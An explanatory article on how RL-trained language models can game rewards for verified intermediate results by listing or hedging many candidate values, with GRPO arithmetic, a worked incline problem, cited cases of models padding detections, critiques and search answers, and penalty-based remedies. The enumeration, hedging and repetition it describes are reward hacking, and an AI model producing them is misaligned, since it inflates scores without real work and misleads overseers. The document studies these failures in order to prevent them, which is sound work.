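# How language models can collect partial credit by listing candidate intermediate results

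## How a reward pays for verified intermediate results

In partial-credit farming, a language model learns to collect reward for correct intermediate results without attempting a coherent solution. This can arise when developers train the model on long scientific problems and reward each intermediate result that a checker marks correct. The model might list fifteen plausible values where the problem has five, or give three different values for one force without choosing between them. This works even if the checker makes no mistakes, because each rewarded value is correct.

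Developers still have a good reason to reward intermediate results. On a long problem, a weak model almost never reaches the right final answer, so a reward based only on that answer gives it little to learn from.

### Reinforcement learning of a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every next token given the text so far. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics olympiad problems, uses the standard terms: the state is the problem statement plus everything the model has written, an action is the next token, and the reward is a number for the quality of the finished reasoning. A sampled output is everything the model writes in one complete attempt at a problem. Outputs for the same problem can differ because each token is drawn according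 to the policy's probabilities.

During training, the model writes several outputs, a program or a second model scores each one, and an update to the first model's weights makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The update contains no information about why an output scored well, so it makes all of that output's text more likely.

A widely used update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of outputs for the same problem, often 16 or so, and gives each one an advantage:

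advantage = (reward of this output − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a group of four outputs with rewards 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.625, and the advantages are about +0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and +0.9. The output with a reward of 0.5 becomes less likely because its reward is below the group's mean. If the other three rewards had been 0, the same 0.5 would have given it a large positive advantage.

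### Why the final answer alone teaches little on long problems

An outcome reward pays 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If every output in a group fails, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G outputs contains at least one success and one failure, when each output succeeds with probability p:

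1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

When the probability p of a correct final answer is small, the chance that a group of G samples carries any signal is roughly G times p. Suppose a policy gets each step of a problem right with probability 0.8, independently, and a single mistake ruins the answer. With 5 steps, p is 0.33 and nearly every group of 16 carries some signal. With 20 steps, p falls to 0.012 and 17% of groups do. With 40 steps, about one group in 470 does.

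*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with a success rate near zero the "dead zone" and reports that plain GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard problem set within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct output and the model's relative performance. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model will fail more problems outright whatever makes it worse.

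In a controlled comparison, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on synthetic word problems of adjustable length (*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*). With an outcome reward and the same amount of training, success rose from 13% to 68% on problems of length 8, but only from 5.6% to 8.4% on problems of length 16. In a separate simulated task, they needed over 12 million samples to see one success.

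*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a binary final reward gives identical credit to the whole output, so even when the model succeeds, training reinforces a redundant step as much as a decisive one.

Rewarding intermediate results provides the missing signal. Fu and colleagues do this by counting the reference points that an output reaches, which they call progressive point matching. With five equally weighted results, there are six possible rewards instead of the two that an outcome reward allows, so attempts in a group can receive different rewards even when none solves the problem. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) make this argument for graded checklists. They argue that early in training, when most outputs are imperfect, partial rewards give a useful ranking of bad, partial and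 nearly complete outputs.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) offers a measure of the gain, the fraction of problems whose group of outputs shows any variation in reward. This measure does not detect farming, because it also counts a group as usable signal when its outputs differ only in how many guesses each one lists.

Rewards of this general kind are already used in physics. *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026) adds weighted scores for physical set-up and mathematical execution to the final-answer reward. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) rewards modelling and steps separately. On its difficult problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 24.2 with the step and answer rewards and 17.6 with the modelling and answer rewards, which fits the idea that long derivations need credit for intermediate steps.

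In these schemes, a judge assesses whether the work is good. An older approach trains a separate model, called a process reward model, on human labels to do this. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes one such effort, which needed 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. A reward for verified intermediate results only checks whether the output contains listed results from a known solution. It does not examine the reasoning that led to them.

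### A block, an incline and a spring

A mechanics problem illustrates how such a reward works. A 2.0 kg block starts from rest and slides 5.0 m down a 30-degree incline with friction coefficient 0.20. It then crosses a frictionless floor and compresses a spring of stiffness 500 N/m. Taking g = 9.8 m/s², how far does the spring compress?

The usual solution has five steps:

- The normal force is mg cos 30° = 17.0 N.
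- Friction is 0.20 times the normal force, or 3.39 N.
- The acceleration is (mg sin 30° − friction) / m = 3.20 m/s².
- The speed at the bottom is √(2 × acceleration × 5.0) = 5.66 m/s.
- The compression is speed × √(m/k) = 0.358 m.

These five values are the reference sub-results, the intermediate and final results for which the reward pays.

### From the output to a number

A reward for verified intermediate results has four stages: compiling a reference list of results, extracting claims from the model's output, matching those claims to the list, and combining the matches into one number. Each stage involves a choice that determines whether a model can increase its reward by listing candidate results.

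Whoever writes the reference list normally follows a single known solution, so some correct work loses credit. A student could solve the incline problem by energy: the block starts with 49.0 J, friction takes 17.0 J, and the remaining 32.0 J compresses the spring by 0.358 m. This solution is correct but contains only three of the five reference values, because it never calculates an acceleration or a speed. Farming depends mainly on how easily a policy can guess the entries without solving the problem. The normal force, for example, is mg cos θ in most textbook incline problems, so a policy can write it down before it has any plan for the spring.

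Extraction determines which parts of the output count as claims. The loosest rule counts every number in the text, while stricter rules read only a designated place. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, trains a physics model with a reward that reads only the last boxed expression in the output, and *Innovator-VL* (2026) instructs a science model to keep its thinking separate from a tagged or boxed answer. Both rules concern a final answer. A reward for five sub-results would need five such places, one per named quantity, and a designer who does not want to impose that format will probably search the text instead. For farming, the relevant choice is whether to limit the number of claims the policy can enter.

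The matcher, a program or a model, then decides whether a claim equals a reference value. Numbers need a tolerance, which varies between papers. Yang accepts errors of up to 1%. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, accept up to 5% because their reference answers come from a simulator and are approximate. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) gives partial credit for errors within 10%.

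On the incline problem, a matcher that ignores names and units would give two credits out of five for the single number 3.3 at a 5% tolerance, because 3.3 is within 5% of both the friction (3.39) and the acceleration (3.20). At 1% it would give none. The matcher also needs to check units, because otherwise the 17.0 J that the block loses to friction would match the normal force of 17.0 N at any tolerance.

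A matcher also needs a rule for responses that give several candidates for one result. Yang evaluates multi-part problems with a language model judge, which is prompted to check whether any of a response's predictions equals the reference answer. Under that wording, a response that boxes three values for one quantity passes if one of them is right. Yang uses this judge only to evaluate finished models, but a training reward with the same rule would directly reward guessing.

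A model can also reach a correct value using incorrect physics. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe problems in which a model can treat a block and a moving wedge as one body and still get the right number. They removed about 15% of their generated questions because simplifying the scene did not change the answer.

Aggregation turns the matches into the reward. Three quantities from information retrieval are useful for this:

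- Recall is the share of reference sub-results that the output contains.
- Precision is the share of the output's claims that are on the reference list.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low whenever either of the two is low.

The simplest reward is recall, the fraction of items on the list that are satisfied. A weighted version divides the total weight of the satisfied items by the total weight of all items. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) uses this version for checklists of 7 to 20 criteria. An outcome reward is the special case of a list with one item.

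*From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) gives credit only for correct results before the first error, so right, right, wrong, right earns two credits, not three. According to the paper, crediting each result independently could create a shortcut for reward hacking. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* instead adds a bonus for the number of calculation steps, which reaches its maximum of 1.0 (out of a total reward of 7.5) once an output has more than four steps.

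Whether a model can farm the reward depends mostly on whether the reward penalizes wrong or superfluous claims. A reward based on recall doesn't, so adding a claim can raise the reward but never lower it.

### Three outputs under the loosest rule

This example uses the loosest extraction rule and plain recall, so the reward is the share of reference values found anywhere in the text. The matcher keeps the strict tolerance of 1%. The three outputs below are invented for illustration, not produced by a model. One is the correct solution. Another is a coherent solution with a single mistake, using mg sin 30° instead of mg cos 30° for the normal force. The last lists three candidates for each quantity, 15 in all.

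| Quantity | Correct solution | Solution with one mistake | List of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal force (N) | 17.0 | 9.8 | 19.6, 17.0, 9.8 |
| Friction (N) | 3.39 | 1.96 | 3.92, 3.39, 1.96 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 3.20 | 3.92 | 2.94, 3.20, 3.92 |
| Speed (m/s) | 5.66 | 6.26 | 5.42, 5.66, 6.26 |
| Compression (m) | 0.358 | 0.396 | 0.343, 0.358, 0.396 |
| **Reward (recall)** | **1.0** | **0** | **1.0** |
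| Precision | 1.0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| F1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The list and the correct solution both earn full marks. The solution with one mistake earns nothing, although four of its five steps are right given the values they started from, and many human examiners would give follow-through credit for those steps. Its final answer is 10.6% too high, so it would be marked wrong even with a 10% tolerance.

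GRPO trains the policy on this ranking. With rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the advantages are +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71, so the update encourages the list as strongly as the correct solution and discourages the genuine attempt that contained an error.

The effect is larger when the policy cannot yet solve the problem, which is the situation partial credit is meant for. In a group with one such list and seven coherent but failed attempts that score 0, the list gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare high score a larger advantage, whether the output that earned it is a breakthrough or a list.

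### Farming, honest partial work and exploration

Partial-credit farming is a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the measured reward without producing the quality the designers wanted. Reward hacking can arise without any plan or intention by the model if some outputs exploit a gap in the reward and training makes them more common.

In Yang's example from physics, the dense version of the *Physics-R1* reward adds small bonuses to the credit for a correct answer: 0.10 for putting an answer in a box, 0.15 for recognisable units and 0.20 for a well-formed fraction. On a problem whose answer is 19.6 N, an output that answers 42.0 but gets all three bonuses scores 0.45, while one that rambles and never gives an answer scores 0. In Yang's illustrative group of eight outputs, their advantages are −0.55 and −1.69, so the update favours wrong answers that get the bonuses over other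 wrong answers.

In training, the plain right-or-wrong reward beat the dense one by 4.9 to 8.9 percentage points on three open-ended benchmarks and trailed by 0.7 on a fourth. The comparison used one training run per reward, and on the benchmark with the 8.9-point gap, repeat runs with the plain reward had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The evidence also applies only by analogy, because Yang's bonuses reward the form of the answer, whereas a reward for sub-results would reward correct physics. Farming is the harder of the two problems to fix, because a better checker does not remove it.

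Enumeration, one of several ways to farm partial credit, means stating many candidate quantities so that some match the reference list. In the incline problem, an output is enumerating if it reports a weight of 19.6 N, a component of 17.0 N perpendicular to the slope and a component of 9.8 N along it, and continues through every formula that might apply. All three values are correct, but the output does not identify which of them the solution needs.

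Hedging means stating two or more incompatible values for the same quantity without choosing one. "The normal force is 19.6 N, or 17.0 N, or 9.8 N" is hedging. At most one of these values can be right, and the output leaves the choice to the matcher. The enumeration has the same numbers with different labels, so a matcher that ignores labels cannot tell the two apart. The 15-item list in the table hedges on all five quantities.

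Padding means adding correct steps that the solution does not need. For example, a model could state that the block takes 1.77 s to reach the bottom and that its momentum there is 11.3 kg m/s. Both values are correct and neither helps to find the compression. They earn no credit under the five-item reference list, but they would if the list happened to include them or if the reward counted any correct step.

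Honest partial work can earn the same credits as farming. Suppose an output finds 17.0 N, 3.39 N and 3.20 m/s², then uses the wrong formula for the speed and carries the error into the compression. It scores 0.6, and it should, because the reward is meant for this kind of progress. Unlike farming, the output gives one value for each quantity, and each later step depends on the values before it.

Exploratory reasoning is harder to separate from hedging. A model that reasons at length before it answers may well calculate a normal force of 19.6 N, then correct it to 17.0 N because the surface is tilted. Both numbers are then in the text, as in the hedged version. The exploratory output drops 19.6 N and calculates the friction from 17.0 N, but a reward that searches the whole text for matching numbers doesn't take this into account.

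## Listing many candidate quantities

Recall does not penalize wrong or unnecessary claims, so a policy can raise its score by stating more candidates, whether or not it understands the problem. Researchers have seen versions of this behaviour in models trained to detect objects, write critiques and answer questions with a search engine. The argument that it could also occur on multi-step scientific problems is based on arithmetic and on analogy with those cases.

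### Why a longer list never scores lower

Suppose the reference list has n results of equal weight, and an output makes a set of claims S. If the policy adds one more claim, c, recall changes by

(number of reference results that c matches and no claim in S matches) / n

This change is zero or positive, because a wrong claim does not reduce the reward. The expected change is positive whenever c has any chance of a new match. The same is true of each further claim. However well the policy can solve the problem, no output has a higher expected reward than the one that lists every candidate it can generate. If the output already contains all n results, adding more claims leaves the reward unchanged.

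This argument compares an output with the same output plus some additions, so it gives at least as much reason to expect an honest attempt with a list attached as a list on its own. A policy that gets each step of a five-step problem right with probability 0.8, where one mistake makes every later value wrong, scores 0.54 on average. If each step offers three plausible formulas, one of them correct, there are 3 candidate values for the first quantity, 9 for the second (three formulas applied to each of three earlier values) and 27 for the third. A list of all 39 is certain to contain the first three reference results, so it scores 0.6 without any judgement about which formula applies. An honest attempt with this list attached scores 0.75 on average.

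Covering the fourth quantity would take another 81 values, and the fifth another 243. Most of the credit from a list therefore comes from the early steps of a solution, where few choices have accumulated.

The main qualification is that every output has a maximum length. When an output reaches that limit, a longer list may displace part of the solution and lower the reward. This does little to discourage short lists, because 39 numbers take up a few hundred tokens and a reasoning model may write thousands on one problem.

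Fu and colleagues deliberately build the same one-way property into progressive point matching. Under their reward, new text can increase the count of reference points but cannot reduce it. They argue that a false start in mathematics does no lasting harm because the solver can always go back to an earlier lemma. That is a good reason not to penalize honest exploration, but the rule also leaves lists of candidate quantities unpenalized.

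Their reward gives full credit for every point once the output reaches the final answer. They also prove that if some policy can reach that answer almost surely, the best policies under their reward are exactly the best policies under an outcome reward. The proof doesn't cover the many worse policies that training passes through first. A policy that cannot yet reach the final answer still earns more by reaching more points, and it can do this by listing candidates. A matcher that accepts the final answer anywhere in a list would also count a guess as reaching the goal.

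### How group comparison reinforces the longer list

Because GRPO compares outputs within a group, a small gain in reward can strongly reinforce an output. Suppose eight outputs each find the first two results and then go wrong, so that each would earn 0.4. One of them also lists a dozen candidate values, one of which happens to match the third result, raising its reward to 0.6. Its advantage is then +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each.

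Those are the same advantages as in the earlier group of eight, where the list earned full marks. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when the other outputs tie, one lucky match reinforces a list as strongly as full marks would.

The eleven candidates that matched nothing become more likely too. As lists become more common in later groups, they are compared with other lists, and a longer list is more likely to contain an extra match. The lists stop growing when outputs reach the length limit or when every output in the group earns the same reward. In the second case all the advantages are zero, so the reward doesn't push the lists to become shorter again.

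The push toward listing candidates is weaker when honest attempts vary a lot in score. If some outputs in the group solve the whole problem and others fail at the first step, one extra credit is small compared with those differences. The push is strongest when all the attempts stall at the same point, which is likely on hard problems.

Training can only reinforce behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally, so it cannot reinforce listing if no output ever contains an extra candidate. This limit probably offers little protection under the loosest extraction rule, because exploratory reasoning already leaves extra numbers in the text.

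### What makes a list cheap

How many candidates a policy must list depends on how likely a blind guess is to match. Some sub-results have very few possible values. For example, the friction on a sliding block points either up or down the slope, so a list of both directions is certain to contain the right one. A short list is also certain to cover a sign or a yes-or-no condition, such as whether a block slips, and nearly certain to cover a small whole number.

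In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when there are few possible answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the models they tested almost never reached a right answer by invalid reasoning. When the task was to choose the better of two responses, right verdicts often came with flawed critiques, at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge model. These figures may be somewhat high, because the researchers judged critiques by their similarity to a human's, and a model can make a good point that the human left out. Each model gave a single verdict, whereas a policy that can state both options does not need to guess.

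Loose tolerances also let a policy cover a whole range of magnitudes without doing any physics, by listing numbers spaced by a constant ratio. At a tolerance of 5%, for example, the number 3.3 matches any reference value from about 3.14 to 3.47. For a relative tolerance t, covering every value from a to b takes ln(b/a) / ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)) numbers, rounded up.

| Tolerance | Numbers to cover 1 to 10 | Numbers to cover 0.1 to 100 |
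|---|---|---|
| 1% | 116 | 346 |
| 5% | 24 | 70 |
| 10% | 12 | 35 |

All five reference values in the incline problem lie between 0.1 and 100. With a 10% tolerance and a matcher that compares only numbers, listing 35 values spaced evenly on a log scale across that range would earn full marks, including credit for the final answer. Even with a 1% tolerance, a few hundred values would be enough.

The table assumes that the matcher ignores the names of quantities and compares each number with all five references. If each claim must name its quantity and is compared only with that quantity's reference, the grid at 10% grows from 35 numbers to 175. A policy can still list candidates, but naming removes accidental matches with other quantities and makes the repetition visible, because the output now has 35 entries for the normal force.

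### Naming every object in the picture

Programs received unearned credit long before language models existed. Wikipedia's article on reward hacking describes a case from around 1983 in Eurisko, a program that evolved its own heuristics. One heuristic, H59, reached the highest possible rating by collecting partial credit for what other heuristics had achieved, though it contributed nothing itself. Listing candidate quantities is different because the list does contain the results that earn credit.

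The clearest example in a trained model comes from object detection. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters that takes images and text. Each prompt gave the model a picture and a list of objects to find, including one to three decoy descriptions taken from other training examples. The model answered with a list of labelled boxes. The true boxes correspond to the reference sub-results in physics problems, and a box around an absent object corresponds to a surplus claim.

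The reward was average precision, a standard measure of detection quality that normally falls when a model draws wrong boxes, so in principle surplus boxes should have lowered the reward. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this measure over categories.

The scoring code removed much of the penalty for wrong guesses. Shen and colleagues used the official evaluation program for COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. For each image, the program skips any category with no object in the reference annotation, so if a picture contains no dog, boxes labelled "dog" do not affect the score. A model that is unsure whether there is a dog should therefore claim one, because the claim can raise its score if the dog is there and cannot lower it otherwise. This dominance argument for listing applied to every category in the prompt.

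Under a version of the reward that counts a box as correct at 50% overlap with the true one, the model's outputs grew much longer during training. The increase was steepest in runs without the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Shen and colleagues also show an output full of duplicated boxes, some correct and some wrong, that still received a relatively high reward.

To counter this, they multiplied the reward by min(1, reference count / predicted count), so an output with twelve boxes for four real objects keeps a third of its score. They trained the same starting model with each reward and tested it on OVDEval, which tests detection from more complex descriptions, and on a filtered part of COCO.

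| Training reward | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Average precision at 50% overlap | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
| mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| mAP with the count factor | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

After training with plain mAP as the reward, the model scored lower on mAP than it had before training. The COCO test covered all 80 categories, so the surplus boxes now counted against the model. Naming everything had raised the reward during training, but it did not raise recall, the share of real objects the model found, on new pictures.

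*VLM-R1* reports a precision of 67.3 in its tables but 57.6 in its text for the model trained with the count factor. Both are well above the 46.0 of the plain reward, but only the higher figure is a large gain over the starting model. The filtered COCO set also left out categories with more than ten boxes, which may favour a model that has learned to output fewer boxes. The result on OVDEval, which did not use that filter, agrees with the COCO result.

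With the count factor, Shen and colleagues saw the model reason about which objects were present before drawing boxes. They call this an "aha moment" and illustrate it with examples, so it is unclear how often it happened. If it was common, penalizing extra boxes also changed how the model approached the task.

This evidence applies to physics only by analogy. An important difference is that the detection prompt gave the model its candidates, while a physics policy has to produce them from formulas it knows, and the number of possible values multiplies from step to step. The flaw in the scoring code could still easily recur. If a designer uses F1 for sub-results, the extraction program might drop any claim it cannot assign to a quantity on the reference list before it calculates precision. An output with five matches and ten dropped claims would then have a precision of 1, so the extra claims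 would again go unpenalized.

### Recall as a reward for critiques

Wang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen-Character team, encountered the problem in a task closer to written reasoning. They were training generative reward models, which are language models that compare two responses, write a critique of them and name the better one. Rewarding only the verdict would reinforce lucky guesses, so they also wanted to reward the critique, based on how it compared with a human's critique of the same pair.

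They first tested several ways to measure the similarity. They took 49 examples, marked by hand whether each model-written critique was correct, and counted how often each measure agreed with the marks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro extracting and comparing the points, recall over all the human's points agreed in 93.9% of cases, the best result of any method. F1 over the same points agreed in 85.7%, and F1 over only the core points, without minor complaints, agreed in 91.8%. Asking a model directly whether the critique was correct matched the marks in 73.5% of cases.

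Recall led by only one example out of 49, with 46 correct (93.9%) versus 45 (91.8%). The lead also depended on which model did the comparing. With the cheaper GPT-5 mini, recall over all points agreed in 81.6% of cases and F1 over core points in 85.7%. Still, nothing in this test suggested that recall was dangerous.

It failed in training because the model learned to write too many critiques, which raised the training reward while benchmark performance fell. Wang and colleagues describe this in an appendix as an engineering observation, without a measured comparison like the one in *VLM-R1*.

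Wang and colleagues instead chose an F1 score computed over core points, which penalizes surplus critiques. In longer runs, which also used a second model trained to predict the critique reward, a different exploit appeared in which the model being trained repeated the same critique many times. Its outputs became very long, the reward for critiques rose implausibly, and the reward for correct verdicts declined. Wang and colleagues then told the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first.

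Repetition can raise an F1 score through double counting. Suppose the human made two points, and the model makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33. If the model states the matching point four times and the comparing model counts each copy, precision rises to 4/7 and F1 to 0.53. In this scheme, a critique earned credit when the similarity exceeded 0.5, so the three extra copies would earn it credit. A reward for physical sub-results has the same weakness if it counts "17.0 N" as a new correct claim each time the output states it.

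The critiques in the static test of 49 examples came from models that had not been trained to maximize recall. In such outputs, a critique that covers more of the human's points is usually better, so recall is a good sign of quality. Training moves the model towards outputs with high recall by whatever route is easiest, and in these runs adding more points was easier than finding insightful ones. High agreement on fixed outputs shows that a measure can rank those outputs, but it gives little information about what a policy will write after hundreds of steps of being rewarded by that measure. A static test would be more informative if it included some deliberately bad outputs, such as long lists and repeated claims, to see how the measure scores them.

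### Search agents and answers that contain the reference

A search agent is a language model that sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and answers a question. The correct answer is often a name or a date, which the agent can phrase in several ways, so designers have tried rewards that accept any answer containing the reference text. Such a reward measures recall against a reference list of one item, which gives the agent an incentive to put more into its answer.

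Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, compared three rewards on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first required an exact match, the second accepted any answer that contained the reference answer, and the third was F1 over words. The second reward often led to long answers that added extraneous information to the correct one.

The damage was modest, however. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the model trained on containment gave an exactly matching answer 53.4% of the time, against 58.0% for the model trained on F1. Their containment scores were almost level, at 65.0% and 65.4%, because a containment test doesn't penalize extra text. The model trained on exact matches did worst overall, with an average containment score of 39.7 across three benchmarks, against 59.5 for the model trained on containment and 60.6 for the one trained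 on F1. Song and colleagues suggest that exact matching is too rigid for open-ended answers. Tightening the matcher to prevent lists can therefore reduce performance more than the lists would have.

Later search agents showed the same behaviour. According to *R1-Searcher++* (2025), models can easily exploit the containment reward by writing longer answers that are more likely to cover the reference. It therefore marks any answer of more than ten words as wrong. This cap limits lists but still allows, for example, five two-word names. *ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that models wrote excessively long answers, which raised the chance of including the correct one, so it switched to an F1 reward. It calls the original reward "exact match", but a long answer would fail a strict exact match, so the reward was presumably some form of containment.

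*MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit account of listing. Its first reward was token recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the model's answer. With this reward, the model added a lot of irrelevant material, which made its answers much longer. Subtracting a length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the model still listed candidates in the remaining space.

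This is unsurprising given the penalty's settings. An answer could be up to eight times as long as the reference without penalty, so if the reference was a single token, the model could offer eight. Each further doubling in length lowered the score by 0.2, up to a maximum deduction of 0.8. An answer sixteen times as long as the reference therefore still scored 0.8 if it contained the reference, while a short wrong answer scored 0.

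Their third reward used a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to judge each answer as correct or incorrect. It ended 34.7 points above the recall reward and 19.5 above the version with the length penalty. The size of these gains is hard to interpret because the same Qwen model produced both the reward and the scores being compared. The judge's instructions also include an example in which an answer that lists several names is marked incorrect. Part of the improvement may come from rejecting such lists, which a much simpler program could do.

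Of these four reports, only *MaskSearch* calls the model's behavior "enumeration." *R1-Searcher* describes extra text more generally, which might include background facts as well as rival answers. Both report that answers got longer when extra text was not penalized.

### Scientific and data-analysis problems

For science and data work, the most relevant sources offer warnings and conjectures, which are weaker evidence than a training comparison. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) trains agents to write programs that analyse data and build predictive models. A program that fails completely scores −10. To give partial credit, the scorer searches the program's printed output for expected messages, such as confirmation that the data has loaded, and adds 0.1 for each one it finds.

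An agent that wrote these messages itself could print all of them and skip the work. This would be the easiest form of enumeration, because the agent would know the whole reference list and would not have to guess. The paper warns of this incentive and uses a separate copy of the model, which is not being trained, to insert the messages.

In mathematics, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) states that policies trained on dense rewards often repeat early steps that are known to earn partial credit. This resembles the repeated critiques more than a list of different candidates. The paper's scoring deducts 0.3 from an output that loops without reaching the right answer, but the total cannot fall below zero. Looping therefore does little to lower the score of an output with little process credit.

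*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) addresses science benchmarks directly, but considers only rewards for the final answer. It conjectures that such rewards teach models to guess an answer and then verify it instead of deriving it. A model can earn the reward by guessing and verifying but not by giving up, and the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by search. The paper makes no causal claim and suggests a controlled training experiment as the next step.

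The conjecture relies on the same reasoning as the argument for listing, since a wrong guess scores no worse than no answer. With a final-answer reward, the model still has to choose which guess to submit. If the reward is recall over sub-results, the model can submit all its guesses, and the matcher credits the correct ones.

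## Putting a price on wrong and surplus claims

A recall reward favours long lists because wrong claims don't lower the score. The obvious remedy is to penalise wrong claims, and several formulas do this. Each sets a different probability threshold above which a guess is worth stating, and some set it so low that a weak policy still gains by listing candidates.

### A fixed charge for each miss

Suppose each match earns 1 and each miss costs c. A claim that matches with probability p changes the expected total by p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if

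p > c / (1 + c)

At c = 0, any guess that might match raises the expected score, as it does under recall. For a claim to raise the expected score at higher values of c, its chance of matching must be more than 20% at c = 1/4, 33% at c = 1/2, 50% at c = 1, and 75% at c = 3.

Multiple-choice tests have long used a version of this rule, known as formula scoring or negative marking. With k options, a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) of a mark, which puts the threshold at 1/k. A random guess has the same chance of being right, so random guessing scores zero on average. *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (Massengill and Shuford, 1966) derived the best strategies for test-takers under six scoring procedures. For formula scoring, *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) shows that someone who wants the highest expected score never does worse by answering than by leaving a blank. With five options, for example,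 a candidate who can rule out one gains 1/16 of a mark on average by guessing among the other four.

In the incline problem, the 15-item list has three candidates per quantity, so the classical correction is c = 1/2. The list earns 5 for its matches and loses 5 for its ten misses, for a total of zero. The same penalty is too low for a result with only two possible values, such as the direction of friction, because listing both directions earns 1 and loses only 1/2. A designer therefore needs either a separate penalty for each quantity or a penalty of at least 1 throughout. At c = 1, stating two competing values for the same quantity never gives a better expected score than stating only the more likely one, because they can't both be more likely than not.

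When a candidate lists more answers than the question asks for, British exam boards deduct one mark for each wrong answer. AQA's *Marking and improving student outcomes in AO2-focused questions* (2019) gives the principle as "right + wrong = wrong". If the question asks for two planets, "Neptune, Mars, Moon" gets one mark and "Neptune, Sun, Mars, Moon" gets none. AQA (2023) applies the same rule to tick boxes.

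Exam marks stop at zero, and a training reward with the same floor deters guessing less than one that can go negative. An output that has earned no credit still scores zero if its first guess is wrong, so the penalty doesn't discourage that guess, whatever the value of c.

GRPO also changes the threshold, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take a group of eight outputs in which seven tie and the eighth is the same except for one extra claim. If the claim matches, the eighth output gets an advantage of +2.65. If it misses, the advantage is −2.65 for any positive charge c, so the threshold in such a group is always one half. A designer who chose c = 1/4 to tolerate reasonable guesses would therefore discourage them. Removing this division restores the intended threshold.

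This distortion helps with long lists. Any penalty above 1/11 gives the earlier list of twelve candidates with one match a net negative score and changes its advantage from +2.65 to −2.65.

### F1 and the weak policy

F1 also puts a price on surplus claims, since they lower precision, but the price depends on how well the rest of the output does. If an output makes m claims, a of which match a reference list of n results, then

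F1 = 2a / (m + n)

Adding a claim that has probability p of producing a new match raises the expected numerator of F1 to 2(a + p) and the denominator to m + n + 1. The expected score rises only if p > a/(m + n), which is half the current F1.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the general result for programs that label items as positive or negative. The rule that maximizes F1 labels an item positive when its probability of being positive is at least half the highest achievable F1. The proof assumes that the distributions of the program's scores are known and that its probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of the items it rates at 30% are positive.

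*Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) shows that a fixed cut-off matches the best possible choice only as the set grows large. On a small set, such as five sub-results, the best choice is still the k most probable items if the labels are independent, but k has to be worked out for that set. The half-F1 rule holds exactly for five sub-results if the length of the reference list is known, because the denominator is then fixed and only the expected number of matches varies. If the length has to be guessed, the policy can follow the rule only approximately.

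Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the cut-off never exceeds one half, and for a weak policy it is much lower. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive, which is worth including if it is the most probable item in the set. If most items in the set have a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the cut-off is about 1/3, so the 10% item should be left out.

They also prove that, to maximize F1, a program with no information, which gives every item the same probability, should label everything positive. Their case study concerns 26,853 subject headings for biomedical articles. If a program loses the features that predict a rare heading, the F1-optimal rule assigns that heading often, a result they call far from desirable.

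The same thing happens on the incline. Suppose a policy can generate the three candidates for each quantity but can only choose among them at random. Choosing one for each quantity gives an expected F1 of 0.33, while listing all 15 candidates gives 0.5.

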